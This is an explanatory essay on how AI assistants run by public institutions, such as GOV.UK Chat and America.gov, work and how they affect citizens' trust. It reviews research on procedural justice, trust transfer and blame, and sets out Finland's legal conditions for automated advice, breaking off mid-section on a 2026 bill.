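# How AI assistants should behave when they speak for public institutions

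## What are public-service assistants, and what do they replace?

A public-service assistant is a chatbot or voice bot through which a public body answers people or acts for them. Tax authorities, benefit offices, health services and national web portals run them. The agency is the public body that deploys the assistant and is responsible for it. The model developer is the company that trained the language model, if the assistant uses one to write its replies.

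StateScoop cites a 2020 tally in which nearly three quarters of American states had deployed chatbots to help staff provide services related to COVID-19. National governments have since built much larger ones. Britain opened GOV.UK Chat to users of its government app in spring 2026, and the White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site's makers advertise it as turning 29,000 websites into one.

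### Three types

The oldest type is the scripted bot. Its designers write answers in advance and list the ways people might ask for each, and the software matches an incoming question to the nearest entry. Norway's welfare administration put one such bot, Frida, on its website years before language models could write usable answers. England's NHS 111 online works similarly, taking a person with symptoms through set questions and then pointing them to a service. The great advantage of a script is that someone at the agency has approved every sentence the public can receive. But when a question does not clearly match one entry, or contains a word the designers did not think of, the person gets the wrong answer or a request to rephrase.

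Other assistants write a new answer to each question. They usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant official documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat works this way. These assistants can handle unusually worded questions and combine information from several pages, but no official has read the answer before it reaches the user.

Agents carry out tasks such as filing a form or ordering a certificate, so a mistake can change somebody's records as well as mislead them. Ukraine's Diia.AI opened in 2025 with a single service, issuing income certificates inside the chat. The British team behind GOV.UK Chat said Diia.AI inspired its own experiments with simple transactions (Government Digital Service, 2025). Britain also plans an agent for job seekers. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*,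 reported in January that the AI company Anthropic had been selected to build and pilot it. Anthropic describes a system that gives career advice, routes people to services and retains context between visits. America.gov only provides information so far, but Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that forms, applications and renewals should follow from 2027.

Real systems do not always fit one category. Since 2022, the US Internal Revenue Service has let some callers set up a tax payment plan through a voice bot, which carries out a transaction but follows a tight script. Estonia designed its Bürokratt as a network of agency chatbots so that one agency's chatbot could pass a question to another's. That design does not determine how each chatbot produces its answers.

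### One question through GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, built the first prototype of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in July 2023. The early version ran on an OpenAI model (GDS, 2024), and the team later moved to Anthropic's Claude. GDS gave app users access without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched the chatbot on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). They made up a little over 1% of the app's 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). In August, GDS still described the chatbot as experimental (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

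GDS often uses the example of a woman who has just had a baby and asks what help she can get. The fullest public account of what happens next comes from DSIT, the science and technology department that GDS belongs to. It dates from October 2025 and describes the version then on trial, so details may have changed.

Before any model receives the question, a simple pattern search checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. Claude then sorts the question by what the person seems to want. A greeting, a request for advice and a question about the rules each need a different reply, and the model picks from strategies that GDS has fixed in advance. An automatic check, or guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions before the system writes an answer.

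The next step is retrieval, in which a separate model, Amazon's Titan, turns the question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. GDS has already split about 100,000 GOV.UK pages by heading into roughly 700,000 pieces and converted each piece in the same way. The search finds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's, so a question about having "just had a baby" can find a page on maternity pay that shares none of its words. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a further step that re-orders the results by type of document, to favour current and relevant guidance. The index updates whenever a department publishes or changes a page. GDS's short case study *GOV.UK Chat* explains that these frequent updates are why GDS prefers retrieval to fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the pages themselves.

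The retrieved pieces then go to Claude with the question and standing instructions to answer only from this guidance and cite the pages used. For the new mother, the answer covers support from the tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the system can give a partial answer. GDS also instructs the model to ignore what it learned in training. A model cannot fully comply, since its command of English comes from the same training, and this is one reason to check the draft as well as the question. The draft reaches the phone only if a second guardrail, also a language model, approves its tone and quality and finds nothing that amounts to advice.

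The woman sees a short answer, links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an average wait of 10.7 seconds and accuracy of 90%. She cannot get anything about her own case, because GOV.UK Chat has no access to the data people provide when they use a government service, according to its privacy notice, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*. It can explain Child Benefit, but it cannot find out whether her claim has arrived. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records.

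### Who controls the answer

Four parties shape what the woman reads. Anthropic, the model developer, trains Claude and so sets its default behaviour, such as how readily it hedges or declines. Anthropic's staff gave advice and engineering support during development, but the company has no access to the questions or answers. Amazon, the vendor, hosts the model and the search index, and it supplied Titan. In smaller projects the vendor often has a much bigger role, because the agency buys a finished chatbot and fills in the content. GDS, the agency, does no training of its own, but it chooses the model, writes its instructions, selects the pages that enter the index and sets the guardrails. The departments write the pages, and GDS warned them that Chat can only be as good as their content.

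Suppose the answer leaves out an important condition, such as a deadline for claiming. The department may never have put the deadline on the page, or the search may have ranked the piece of the page containing it too low. Or Claude may have had the right piece but dropped the deadline while summarising, and the guardrail let the draft through. A department's editor can fix the first fault and GDS the second. The third may need new instructions from GDS or a better model from the developer. In each case, the woman sees only that the government gave her an incomplete answer.

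The layers are harder to make out on America.gov. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, operates the site, and the National Design Studio, a White House team, built it. The country's chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, has said that it uses the models Grok and Gemini, but Scribner notes that the site does not prominently identify them. At launch, its answers included the statement that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, contrary to the president's claims. Later the site began declining some political questions. Users cannot tell who made that change, or at which layer.

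### The official at the desk

Without a chatbot, the new mother might have rung a helpline or gone to an office. Some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, Trendall reports, and DSIT believes that GOV.UK Chat could deal with up to half of the queries. Besides explaining the rules, the official who answers those calls can open the caller's file, notice a missing form, ask about an older child the caller hasn't mentioned, and hear when the caller hasn't understood. But she may also be curt or wrong, and she is only available during office hours.

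In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for welfare workers, teachers, police officers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have substantial discretion in how they do it. He argued that their rules are too vague or too many to settle every case, and that they never have enough time, so they develop routines for whom to see first, how much to explain and when to let a late form pass. For the people they serve, those routines are in effect the policy, whatever the legislature intended. Lipsky did not think this was always benign, because an official who can bend a rule for someone in trouble can also use her discretion to wear down a caller she finds tiresome.

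Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in 2002 that computers were taking this discretion away from clerks. They studied the Dutch agencies that award student grants and process traffic fines. At first officials stayed in place but worked through screens that structured each case for them. Later the software handled most cases from start to finish, and the discretion passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT specialists who translated the law into code.

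That account only partly fits a system like GOV.UK Chat, which doesn't decide cases as the Dutch systems did. Departments keep their discretion over who gets what, but discretion over the explanation moves. Someone has to choose what to mention first, what to leave out, and which questions to turn away as requests for advice, and GDS makes many of these choices once for everybody. A second difference seems to me more troubling for any theory of accountable design.

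The designers of a grants system wrote its rules line by line and could look up why it produced a result. GDS can instruct a language model and test it, but part of what Lipsky found in clerks' habits now depends on how a general-purpose model was trained, and its developer did not build it specifically for British family benefits.

Using an assistant also resembles talking to an official more than filling in an online form did. Alishani, Homburg and Velsberg (2025), in *Public Encounters and Government Chatbots*, describe systems that mimic face-to-face interaction and adjust their language to each citizen's way of communicating. A person may reasonably expect such a system to do the other things an official does, including checking their file.

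There is little evidence on how much of officials' work chatbots have taken over. *Uncovering the Results of AI Chatbot Use in the Public Sector* (Chen and Gasco-Hernandez, 2025), a University at Albany study, draws on interviews with officials and employees from 22 US state agencies. The bots mostly handled routine questions, which left staff more time for complex cases. The effect on total workload was unclear, according to *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026), a summary of the findings. Some agencies saw fewer calls and emails, while at others demand shifted between channels. Agencies more consistently reported learning from chat logs which questions people asked and where official vocabulary differed from everyday speech, and several rewrote web pages as a result. The bots worked alongside phones and email and did not replace them.

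The interviewees all worked for the agencies, so the study cannot establish whether the public was better served. Chen and Gasco-Hernandez presented an early version in 2022, so many of the interviews probably concern scripted bots. The findings may not fully apply to assistants that compose answers, which can take over more of the conversation.

### No other provider

A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, but a citizen who dislikes an agency's chatbot can usually only stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. There is one tax authority, and only the benefit office can grant the benefit. When an agency puts a bot on its phone line, as the US Social Security Administration has done, callers have no competitor to ring. They can sometimes get information from an accountant, a charity or a commercial chatbot, but they must still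 return to the agency for the thing they need. Many also contact the agency at a difficult time. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes people who need food, health care or money and first encounter a chatbot.

People may also have fewer ways to reach government services. On the day America.gov opened, the president signed an order directing all agencies to integrate their websites with it, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*, says only that the order requires agencies to integrate many of their services.

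When people can't go elsewhere for a service, heavy use of an assistant is poor evidence that they trust it, because they may have no better way to reach the institution.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution or system. The new mother trusts GOV.UK Chat if she acts on its answer without opening the links. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance, and people can misjudge it in either direction. GOV.UK Chat is trustworthy if, for example, its answer matches the current guidance and would have included a warning if the guidance had not covered her question.

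An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to be obeyed, as when a tax office acts within the law and follows fair procedures. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the institution has that right. For example, a man who loses a tax appeal may still accept that the office was entitled to rule on it.

Advice is information about rules or steps, while a decision settles a person's rights or duties. "You can claim Child Benefit once you have registered the birth" is advice, and a letter refusing the claim is a decision. The Government Digital Service uses "advice" more narrowly when it writes that Chat does not attempt to provide advice. It can only mean recommendations about what a particular person should do, since explaining the rules is Chat's whole purpose.

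The difference between advice and a decision matters because the right to appeal usually applies to decisions. Under the heading of appeals and review, DSIT states that GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists any decisions. But if a wrong answer convinces the new mother that she does not qualify, she may never apply. She then loses the money just as she would after a refusal, but has no decision to appeal.

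## How can an assistant change trust in the institution behind it?

Suppose the new mother learns a year later that GOV.UK Chat misled her and that she could have claimed Child Benefit. She may think less of the chatbot, of the tax authority that pays the benefit, or of government in general, or she may blame only herself for not opening the links. Researchers have several accounts of how an encounter like hers affects trust in an institution, which focus on whether people get what they came for, whether they feel fairly treated, how trust in an agency and trust in its assistant affect each other, and whether people feel they still have some control over the state. Each account implies different advice about how an assistant should behave.

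### Getting what one came for

On the simplest account, the performance account, people trust an office that gives them what they need and lose trust in one that doesn't. If this is right, an assistant earns trust for its agency by solving problems, and a friendly tone or an apology adds little. The agency also gains no trust merely from deflection, which means ending an enquiry without staff contact, whether or not the person got an answer. An agency that measures deflection counts a man who gives up halfway through a chat as a saved phone call, but he may leave with a low opinion of the agency.

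Scholars of public administration doubted this account before anyone applied it to AI. Steven Van de Walle and Geert Bouckaert argued in 2003 that cause and effect may run the other way, since someone who already trusts the government tends to judge the same service more favorably. With Jarl Kampen, they later found in Flemish survey data that a bad experience with an agency affected people's views much more than a good one. If the same is true of assistants, several correct answers may not make up for a wrong one.

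*When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) surveyed 1,058 adults in Estonia in the summer of 2024. Each respondent read two short stories. In one, a character asks a virtual assistant how to renew a passport, and in the other, a character uses it to find medical help and book an appointment. The researchers randomly varied how much information the assistant asked for and whether it explained its answer, then asked respondents whether they would use such an assistant themselves. Neither change made a measurable difference to intended use.

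People's intention to use the assistant depended much more on whether they thought it would be useful. In the passport story, each extra point on a seven-point usefulness scale went with about 0.75 of a point more on intended use. For the medical booking the figure was only 0.19, and trust in the technology was the stronger predictor. Each extra point of trust there went with 0.63 of a point more on intended use, compared with 0.10 in the passport story.

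This is fairly weak support for the performance account. Respondents had only read about the assistant, and they judged its usefulness and whether they intended to use it in the same sitting, so one general feeling could have produced both answers. Intending to use an assistant is also different from trusting the agency that runs it.

### Being treated fairly

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people judge an authority more by how it treats them than by what it gives them. Procedural justice means fair treatment, whether or not the outcome favours the person. Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Some had dealt with the authorities in between, so he could compare their views before and after. People who got a bad outcome still tended to see the authority as legitimate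 if they thought the procedure had been fair.

Tyler and his colleagues usually describe four parts of fair treatment: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Voice is the chance to put one's own case. An assistant gives people voice if it lets them describe a problem in their own words and passes the description to someone who can act on it. Atlanta's chatbot for non-emergency city services did this badly. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user who had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem to open a case. The bot recognised only the keywords in its database.

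Respect includes courtesy and regard for a person's rights. A language model can easily produce polite sentences, so people may come to take them less seriously. An assistant probably shows more respect by telling people how to complain, or by not making them type the same details three times.

Trustworthy motives are harder to show. People want to believe that an authority is trying to do right by them, but an assistant gives them no face or record to judge. They can only guess why the agency installed it, because an agency may install the same chatbot to help people at midnight or to employ fewer staff.

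Neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone, and a machine may do this better than a clerk. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), a Chinese study of online government services, cites research by Castelo (2024) suggesting that people who perceive more government corruption may prefer AI-based services, because they hope to avoid a biased or dishonest official. If so, heavy use of the assistant would be a sign of distrust in the institution. The preference also only makes sense if the clerks are the source of the corruption, because the same government chooses the assistant's instructions and writes the rules behind them.

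Comparing staff with AI can also change how people see them. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* summarises a study of hiring decisions in which thinking about AI made people more aware of human bias. If the same happens in public services, an assistant could lower trust in an agency's officials even if it made no mistakes.

How much people trust a government chatbot seems to depend on the subject. In an online survey experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki (2020) found that people trusted the idea of one less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. Later researchers disagree about why. Alishani and Homburg suggest that parental support calls for judgement, while waste rules are predictable. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* attributes the result to emotional demands in one passage and to risk in another.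 Questions about raising a child differ from questions about rubbish in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters. The reason is important to an agency because a warmer style might help if people want sympathy, but only a more reliable assistant or access to a person would help if they are worried about the consequences of a mistake.

Being able to comment on a decision can make it seem fairer even when the comments cannot change it. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment before the experimenter set a target for their task, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, and some could not comment at all. Those who commented too late thought the procedure was less fair than those who commented in time did, but fairer than those who had no say did. An assistant that invites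 people to explain their situation and answers with sympathy might therefore make an agency seem fairer even if nobody reads what they wrote.

Tyler's own evidence comes from the police and courts, which make decisions about people. It is unclear whether people want to have a voice when an assistant only explains the rules, though they probably do when the explanation doesn't fit their case.

### Trust that spreads

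According to trust transfer theory, a person who trusts something familiar will extend that trust to something unfamiliar if the two seem closely connected. The theory predicts that an official logo and web address will make people who trust an agency readier to believe its new assistant's answers, and that the same logo will put off people who distrust the agency. This transfer is risky because a language model may not deserve the trust that the agency's staff and web pages earned over many years.

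*Trusting Humans or Bots?* tests the theory with 318 Chinese adults. They read either good or bad news about the government and then imagined asking an official website about an agency's office hours. Some read that a person would answer, others that a chatbot would. People whose trust in the government was one standard deviation higher scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on trust in the service (standardised coefficient 0.36). Trust in the service strongly predicted willingness to use it (0.64).

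Trust in government generally carried over more strongly to a human official than to a chatbot. The reverse was true only among people who saw little risk in the exchange. One possible reason is that a chatbot has no legal standing and people may find it hard to tell who would be accountable for a mistake.

The respondents also saw somewhat more risk in the chatbot and were less willing to use it, but they did not trust the service significantly less. Even the difference in perceived risk is uncertain, because a preliminary check in the same paper found no significant difference between the two groups' average scores on any measure. Nine in ten respondents had a university degree, and little is at stake in a question about office hours.

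The Estonian survey seems to contradict the theory. Each additional point of trust in government was associated with an increase of less than 0.04 points in intended use, which was not statistically significant. Alishani and Homburg conclude that agencies should build confidence in the technology itself rather than rely on institutional trust alone.

But the two results may be compatible. The Estonian analysis held perceived usefulness and trust in technology constant. If people who trust the government are readier to believe that its chatbot works, and use it for that reason, then holding those beliefs constant removes the effect of trust in government. The Chinese model includes a similar path, from trust in government through trust in the service to intended use. A modest path of this kind is also possible in the Estonian data, because the paper's statistics imply that the other attitudes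 account for about a fifth of the variation in trust in government. The Estonian analysis therefore shows that trust in government adds almost nothing once the other attitudes are known, but not that it has no role.

People may also trust a public institution's assistant because they already trust commercial chatbots. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. On public services, 70.8% trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots at least somewhat, including 23.5% who trusted it very much. Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts, online search, and friends and family. Regular users had roughly three to four and a half times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the topic. A single survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people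 who already trust them use them more.

The questions were about chatbots in general, so they don't measure trust in GOV.UK Chat. Still, many people will probably come to a government assistant with expectations from using ChatGPT or Claude. They may then trust a weak assistant too much, or be disappointed when a careful one declines questions that a commercial chatbot would answer.

The theory also predicts that an assistant will change what people think of the agency behind it, and that this effect will be stronger the more official the assistant looks. An agency that brands a trial chatbot as the voice of the government would then take on more of the blame for its mistakes.

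### The feeling of losing control

An assistant could work well and treat people politely and still leave them feeling that nobody is in charge. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) examine this using principal-agent theory, which is about what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) without being able to watch or control everything it does. They treat the public as the ultimate principal and AI as the agent. They expect trouble if people cannot understand how the AI reaches its results (assessability), if the government can no longer manage without it (dependency), or if people cannot effectively challenge what it does (contestability).

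To test this, they showed 1,198 people in Britain vignettes about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. Some vignettes described officials doing the work, as they do now. Others described AI doing routine parts of it and stressed the advantages. The rest described the same advantages but added a paragraph about one of the three problems. Everyone read one vignette on each subject and then answered questions about trust in government, loss of control and how much AI the state should use.

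Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the average loss-of-control score by 0.36 points from 4.14. When the vignette mentioned one of the problems, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the loss-of-control score rose to about 5.4. The share of respondents above the midpoint on loss of control was 45.4% with officials in charge and 81.6% among those who read about dependency. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

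In a pre-test with 301 people, reading that AI decisions were hard to contest made people agree less, by 0.9 of a point, that one could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. Of the findings on AI in government here, this is the closest to Tyler's idea of voice.

The size of the effects depends a good deal on the wording of the vignettes. No vignette described officials becoming more efficient, so the rise in trust may be a response to better service and not to AI. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is close to the benefit that respondents had just read about. The added paragraphs presented a problem with no remedy, so although the experiment shows that people dislike AI they cannot challenge, it does not show how far a good appeals process would restore their trust.

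The control account nonetheless makes the distinctive prediction that a fast and accurate assistant may raise trust while weakening people's sense of control. A satisfaction survey could easily miss that loss. The remedies are also unusual because most lie outside the conversation. The agency needs a way for people to challenge an answer, an official who can overrule it, and enough trained staff to keep working if the agency switches the assistant off.

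The effect should also be stronger for assistants that act than for those that only explain. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports that a survey by the research group CIP found high trust in AI for advice and information, but less where AI acts with more autonomy. Tax, welfare and bail are also closer to decisions than to the questions GOV.UK Chat answers, so the British results may be a better guide to agents like Ukraine's Diia.AI than to assistants that only give information.

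### When the assistant gets it wrong

Few studies have directly tested whether a chatbot's failure lowers trust in the agency that runs it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) comes closest, with 13 studies and 3,724 participants. In one study, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care the state had cut from 56 hours to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the calculation, others that a person had. Everyone then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of mistake in Kentucky.

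People expected the second algorithm to fail more than they expected the second person to, with averages of 5.32 and 4.84 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation). Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much alike and humans as individuals. In support of this, the gap disappeared when participants read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision in the second state.

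If assistants work the same way, one agency's bad chatbot could damage trust in another agency's good one. An agency would then have an interest in telling people how its assistant differs from others and who checks it.

In a study that measured trust more directly, 200 people read that police in Allegheny County had failed in monitoring child abuse, then rated their trust in the Rhode Island police. Trust averaged 4.02 when both forces used a person for the work and 2.52 when both used an algorithm. The effect size was 1.13, which is very large for this kind of research. But no group read about an algorithm that hadn't failed, so some of the difference may reflect an existing dislike of police algorithms. The study also measured trust in Rhode Island's police, not in the force whose system had failed. And all 13 studies concerned systems that make or support decisions, not assistants that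 answer questions.

In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As had 257 people use a prototype that sometimes failed to understand them. This is closer to what happens in a public-service chat, but they studied trust in the chatbot, not in the organisation behind it.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 144 comments left by users of Atlanta's city chatbot, and interviewed 16 officials, community leaders and residents. Many found the bot tedious. One asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Yet people blamed its poor understanding on the technology, not on the city's government. On this evidence, a clumsy chatbot may do less harm to an agency than trust transfer theory suggests.

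There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The interviewees were unusually interested in civic life, and most had used the city's service line more than five times, so the chatbot was not their only experience of the city. The chatbot handled under 3% of requests. Its failures were also obvious. A person who has to rephrase a request five times knows that the software is failing, but someone who receives a fluent wrong answer about a benefit may see no sign of a fault, and if she later discovers the mistake, she may well conclude that the government misinformed her.

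Studies disagree about how the use of AI affects the blame people place on public institutions. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that people held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by officials. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) surveyed 1,098 people in China about administrative errors and found that they blamed the authorities less when AI had made or helped make the error. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites research by Liang and colleagues in which people were less inclined to blame an AI for a service failure and more inclined to hold the government institution responsible.

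The country and the type of failure may each explain some of this. Discrimination suggests that someone designed or approved an unfair system, while an error can look like bad luck. The comparison people make also matters, because someone may blame the agency more than they blame its chatbot, and still blame the agency less than if an official had made the same mistake.

Respondents in the Dutch study also assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed its algorithm in-house than to one that had used an outside developer. An agency could therefore escape some blame by outsourcing, even though it still chose the system and decided where to use it. GOV.UK Chat, an in-house service that runs on an outside company's model, falls somewhere in between. It would be bad if the agencies that take the most control of their assistants also received the most blame for them.

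Trust is also separate from blame. The new mother could hold the tax authority fully responsible for a wrong answer and still trust it more than before, because it apologised and backdated her claim. She could also blame nobody and stop asking. Knowing whom people blame helps an agency decide who should apologise, but the agency can't tell from this whether people will come back.

### From vignettes to real dealings

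Most of these studies measure what people say minutes after reading a story, but the practical question is what people will think after years of dealing with an agency's assistant. Their trust by then could be higher or lower than the studies found.

A vignette gives people information that real users lack. Participants in the American studies learned that a review had found most of the calculations wrong. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax deadline usually receives no such report, and may discover a mistake only when a penalty arrives, if at all. Mistakes that nobody notices do not lower trust, so trust in a poor assistant may stay high for a long time and then fall suddenly when a newspaper or an auditor exposes the pattern.

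Vignettes also make people think about AI. Wuttke and colleagues disabled the continue button for 30 seconds so that respondents would read the text properly. Somebody who wants to know when the council collects garden waste may rarely think about democratic control. The feeling of lost control may therefore be weaker in daily life than in the experiment. Or it may build up slowly, as people repeatedly find that they cannot reach anyone who can change an answer.

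Wuttke and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online panel that people join voluntarily, as did Enock and Margetts. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 92.7% of respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. People who are comfortable online are easy to recruit and probably find a chatbot easy to use, but many of the people who most need a benefit office are not comfortable online.

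Trials with working chatbots are rarer. BIT, a British company that began inside government as the Behavioural Insights Team, ran one with the innovation charity Nesta. BIT (2024) reports that just over 5,000 British adults took part in an online experiment with chatbots on government webpages. It found that telling people about AI's risks had no effect on their trust in AI, and concluded that using the bot influenced attitudes more than knowing about it did. If so, surveys of people who have only read about assistants could be misleading. But the finding is about trust in AI, not in the government, and it comes from a single session in which participants had no claim or tax bill of their own at stake.

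In a better study, an agency would introduce its assistant in some regions before others, choosing the regions at random. Researchers would ask the same people about the agency beforehand and again a year later, much as Tyler did in Chicago. With users' permission, they could also check whether each person had received correct answers. This would show whether the assistant changed trust in the agency, and whether trust rose only among people who had received correct answers. Without that last comparison, the agency could not tell whether a rise in trust was deserved.

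### More trust, or better-placed trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill would question whether raising trust is the right aim. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, she argues that trust is valuable only when people place it in someone who deserves it. A person who trusts a swindler would be better off trusting less. The sensible aim is therefore to help people trust only the trustworthy, which a general campaign for more trust cannot do.

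O'Neill argues that people and institutions are trustworthy when they are competent, honest and reliable in particular tasks, and that others can judge this only if they have evidence they can understand and check. An institution should therefore first become trustworthy and then provide that evidence. Publishing large amounts of information is not enough, because few people can use it. O'Neill is also sceptical of opinion polls about trust, because they collect general attitudes, whereas people normally decide whether to trust a particular person to do a particular thing.

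By this standard, whether it is good that British adults highly trust chatbots on public services depends on which chatbots they use and how often the answers are right. An official logo on an assistant is evidence of who runs it, but not of its accuracy. The links under an answer from GOV.UK Chat are better evidence, if people can use the linked page to check the answer. A new mother who opens a link, finds a condition that the summary left out and decides not to rely on the answer has judged it well, but an agency that measures only trust would count her decision as a loss.

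The main reply to O'Neill is that institutions need to be trusted as well as trustworthy. A tax authority cannot audit everybody, so it relies on what the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. Most people pay because they think the system is fair and believe that others are paying too, but this willingness is backed by the threat of penalties. Tyler found that people also obey the law more readily when they regard the authorities as legitimate. If nobody believes an agency is fair, it will collect less tax and persuade fewer people to follow its advice, even if it is perfectly fair.

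People can also be harmed by trusting too little. In one of the studies by Longoni and colleagues, 201 people who were pregnant or had young children read about mistakes in calculating a benefit for poor families. They were less inclined to apply for the benefit if an algorithm had made the mistakes and their own state also used one (effect size 0.55). Someone who needs the money but doesn't apply goes without it, even if her own state's system is reliable.

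O'Neill can accept most of this. In her view, refusing to trust a reliable benefit office is also a mistake, and the remedy is to give people better evidence. The disagreement is about methods that raise trust without improving the service or giving people any reason to rely on it. These might include a warm tone, a request for comments that nobody reads, or publicity about speed that leaves out the error rate. Someone who cares mainly about perceived legitimacy may accept such methods if the agency is good and needs public cooperation. O'Neill would have to reject them, because they would work just as well for a bad agency, and people could no longer tell good agencies from bad ones.

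O'Neill has the stronger case on public-service assistants, partly because agencies do not yet know how reliable these systems are across all the questions people ask. The British experiment on loss of control adds a practical reason, since an agency that wins trust by publicising only the benefits of AI could lose it once people learn about the problems.

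## What do law and model developers already require?

Public bodies in Denmark and Norway use many chatbots, but neither country has a law specifically about automated advice from agencies. Finland has had such a law since May 2023. It directly regulates how an agency's chatbot behaves, and in June 2026 the government proposed rewriting it so that agencies could use generative AI. Elsewhere, an agency mostly has to work out its duties from general laws on AI and personal data. If its assistant runs on a commercial language model, the developer's rules also limit what the agency can make the assistant do.

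### Finland's six conditions

The Finnish rule is section 6 a of the Digital Services Act. Under Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), the text in the official statute book, an agency may give advice through an automated service that exchanges messages with people in real time if:

1. the advice does not produce an official decision;
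2. the agency has made sure beforehand that the information is sound;
3. the agency has made sure beforehand that the service uses good language;
4. the agency tells users that they are exchanging messages with an automated service;
5. users can contact a person at the agency to continue their business;
6. users can save the conversation.

The agency must also monitor the quality of the advice and name someone responsible for doing so. Agencies that already had bots got 18 months to make them comply.

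The condition about decisions separates advice from automated decision-making, which has its own rules in Finland's Administrative Procedure Act. According to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), the bill that would rewrite section 6 a, agencies read the condition in different ways, but lawmakers never meant it to stop an agency from offering advice and a decision in the same visit.

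People have a right to contact a person, but the agency does not have to provide one immediately or inside the chat, so a phone line with opening hours is presumably enough. The right therefore does not guarantee a handover, in which the assistant passes someone to a member of staff, ideally with the conversation attached. People also have a right to save the conversation, which gives them evidence of what the assistant told them. They may need it because Finnish courts sometimes protect those who relied on wrong official advice.

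The section applies to voice and text bots, but not to tools that only staff use. It doesn't require any agency to have a bot.

### Why generated answers could not qualify

A scripted bot can meet these conditions because an official can read every answer before the public does. Norway's Frida would probably meet them, since it uses AI only to interpret the question and staff define the answers in advance. An assistant like GOV.UK Chat would not, because although GDS can check the pages in its index, Claude writes the answer after the question arrives, and the guardrail that approves it is another language model.

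Finnish lawmakers intended this. Section 118 of the constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone who suffers a wrong or a loss through an official's unlawful act or neglect can demand a prosecution and claim damages. It is usually clear who is responsible when a clerk gives bad advice, but many people help produce an automated answer. The drafters of the 2023 rule could not settle which of them should be liable for an answer composed by AI, and they also wanted to see how the EU would regulate the technology. Checking every answer in advance avoided the problem, because somebody had approved each one.

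Checking answers in advance kept the service narrow. *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (2026), a statement by Finland's Ministry of Justice, repeats the government's assessment that bots were practical only for the most common questions, and then only in general terms. A scripted bot can still pick the wrong entry, so checking in advance does not guarantee a correct answer, but the Finnish Government accepts that errors may be harder to spot when AI composes the answer.

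### The 2026 bill

The government's bill, HE 106/2026, is dated 4 June 2026. An earlier working group, which included the tax administration and the social insurance institution, had concluded that new technology could help agencies maintain their service despite staff cuts.

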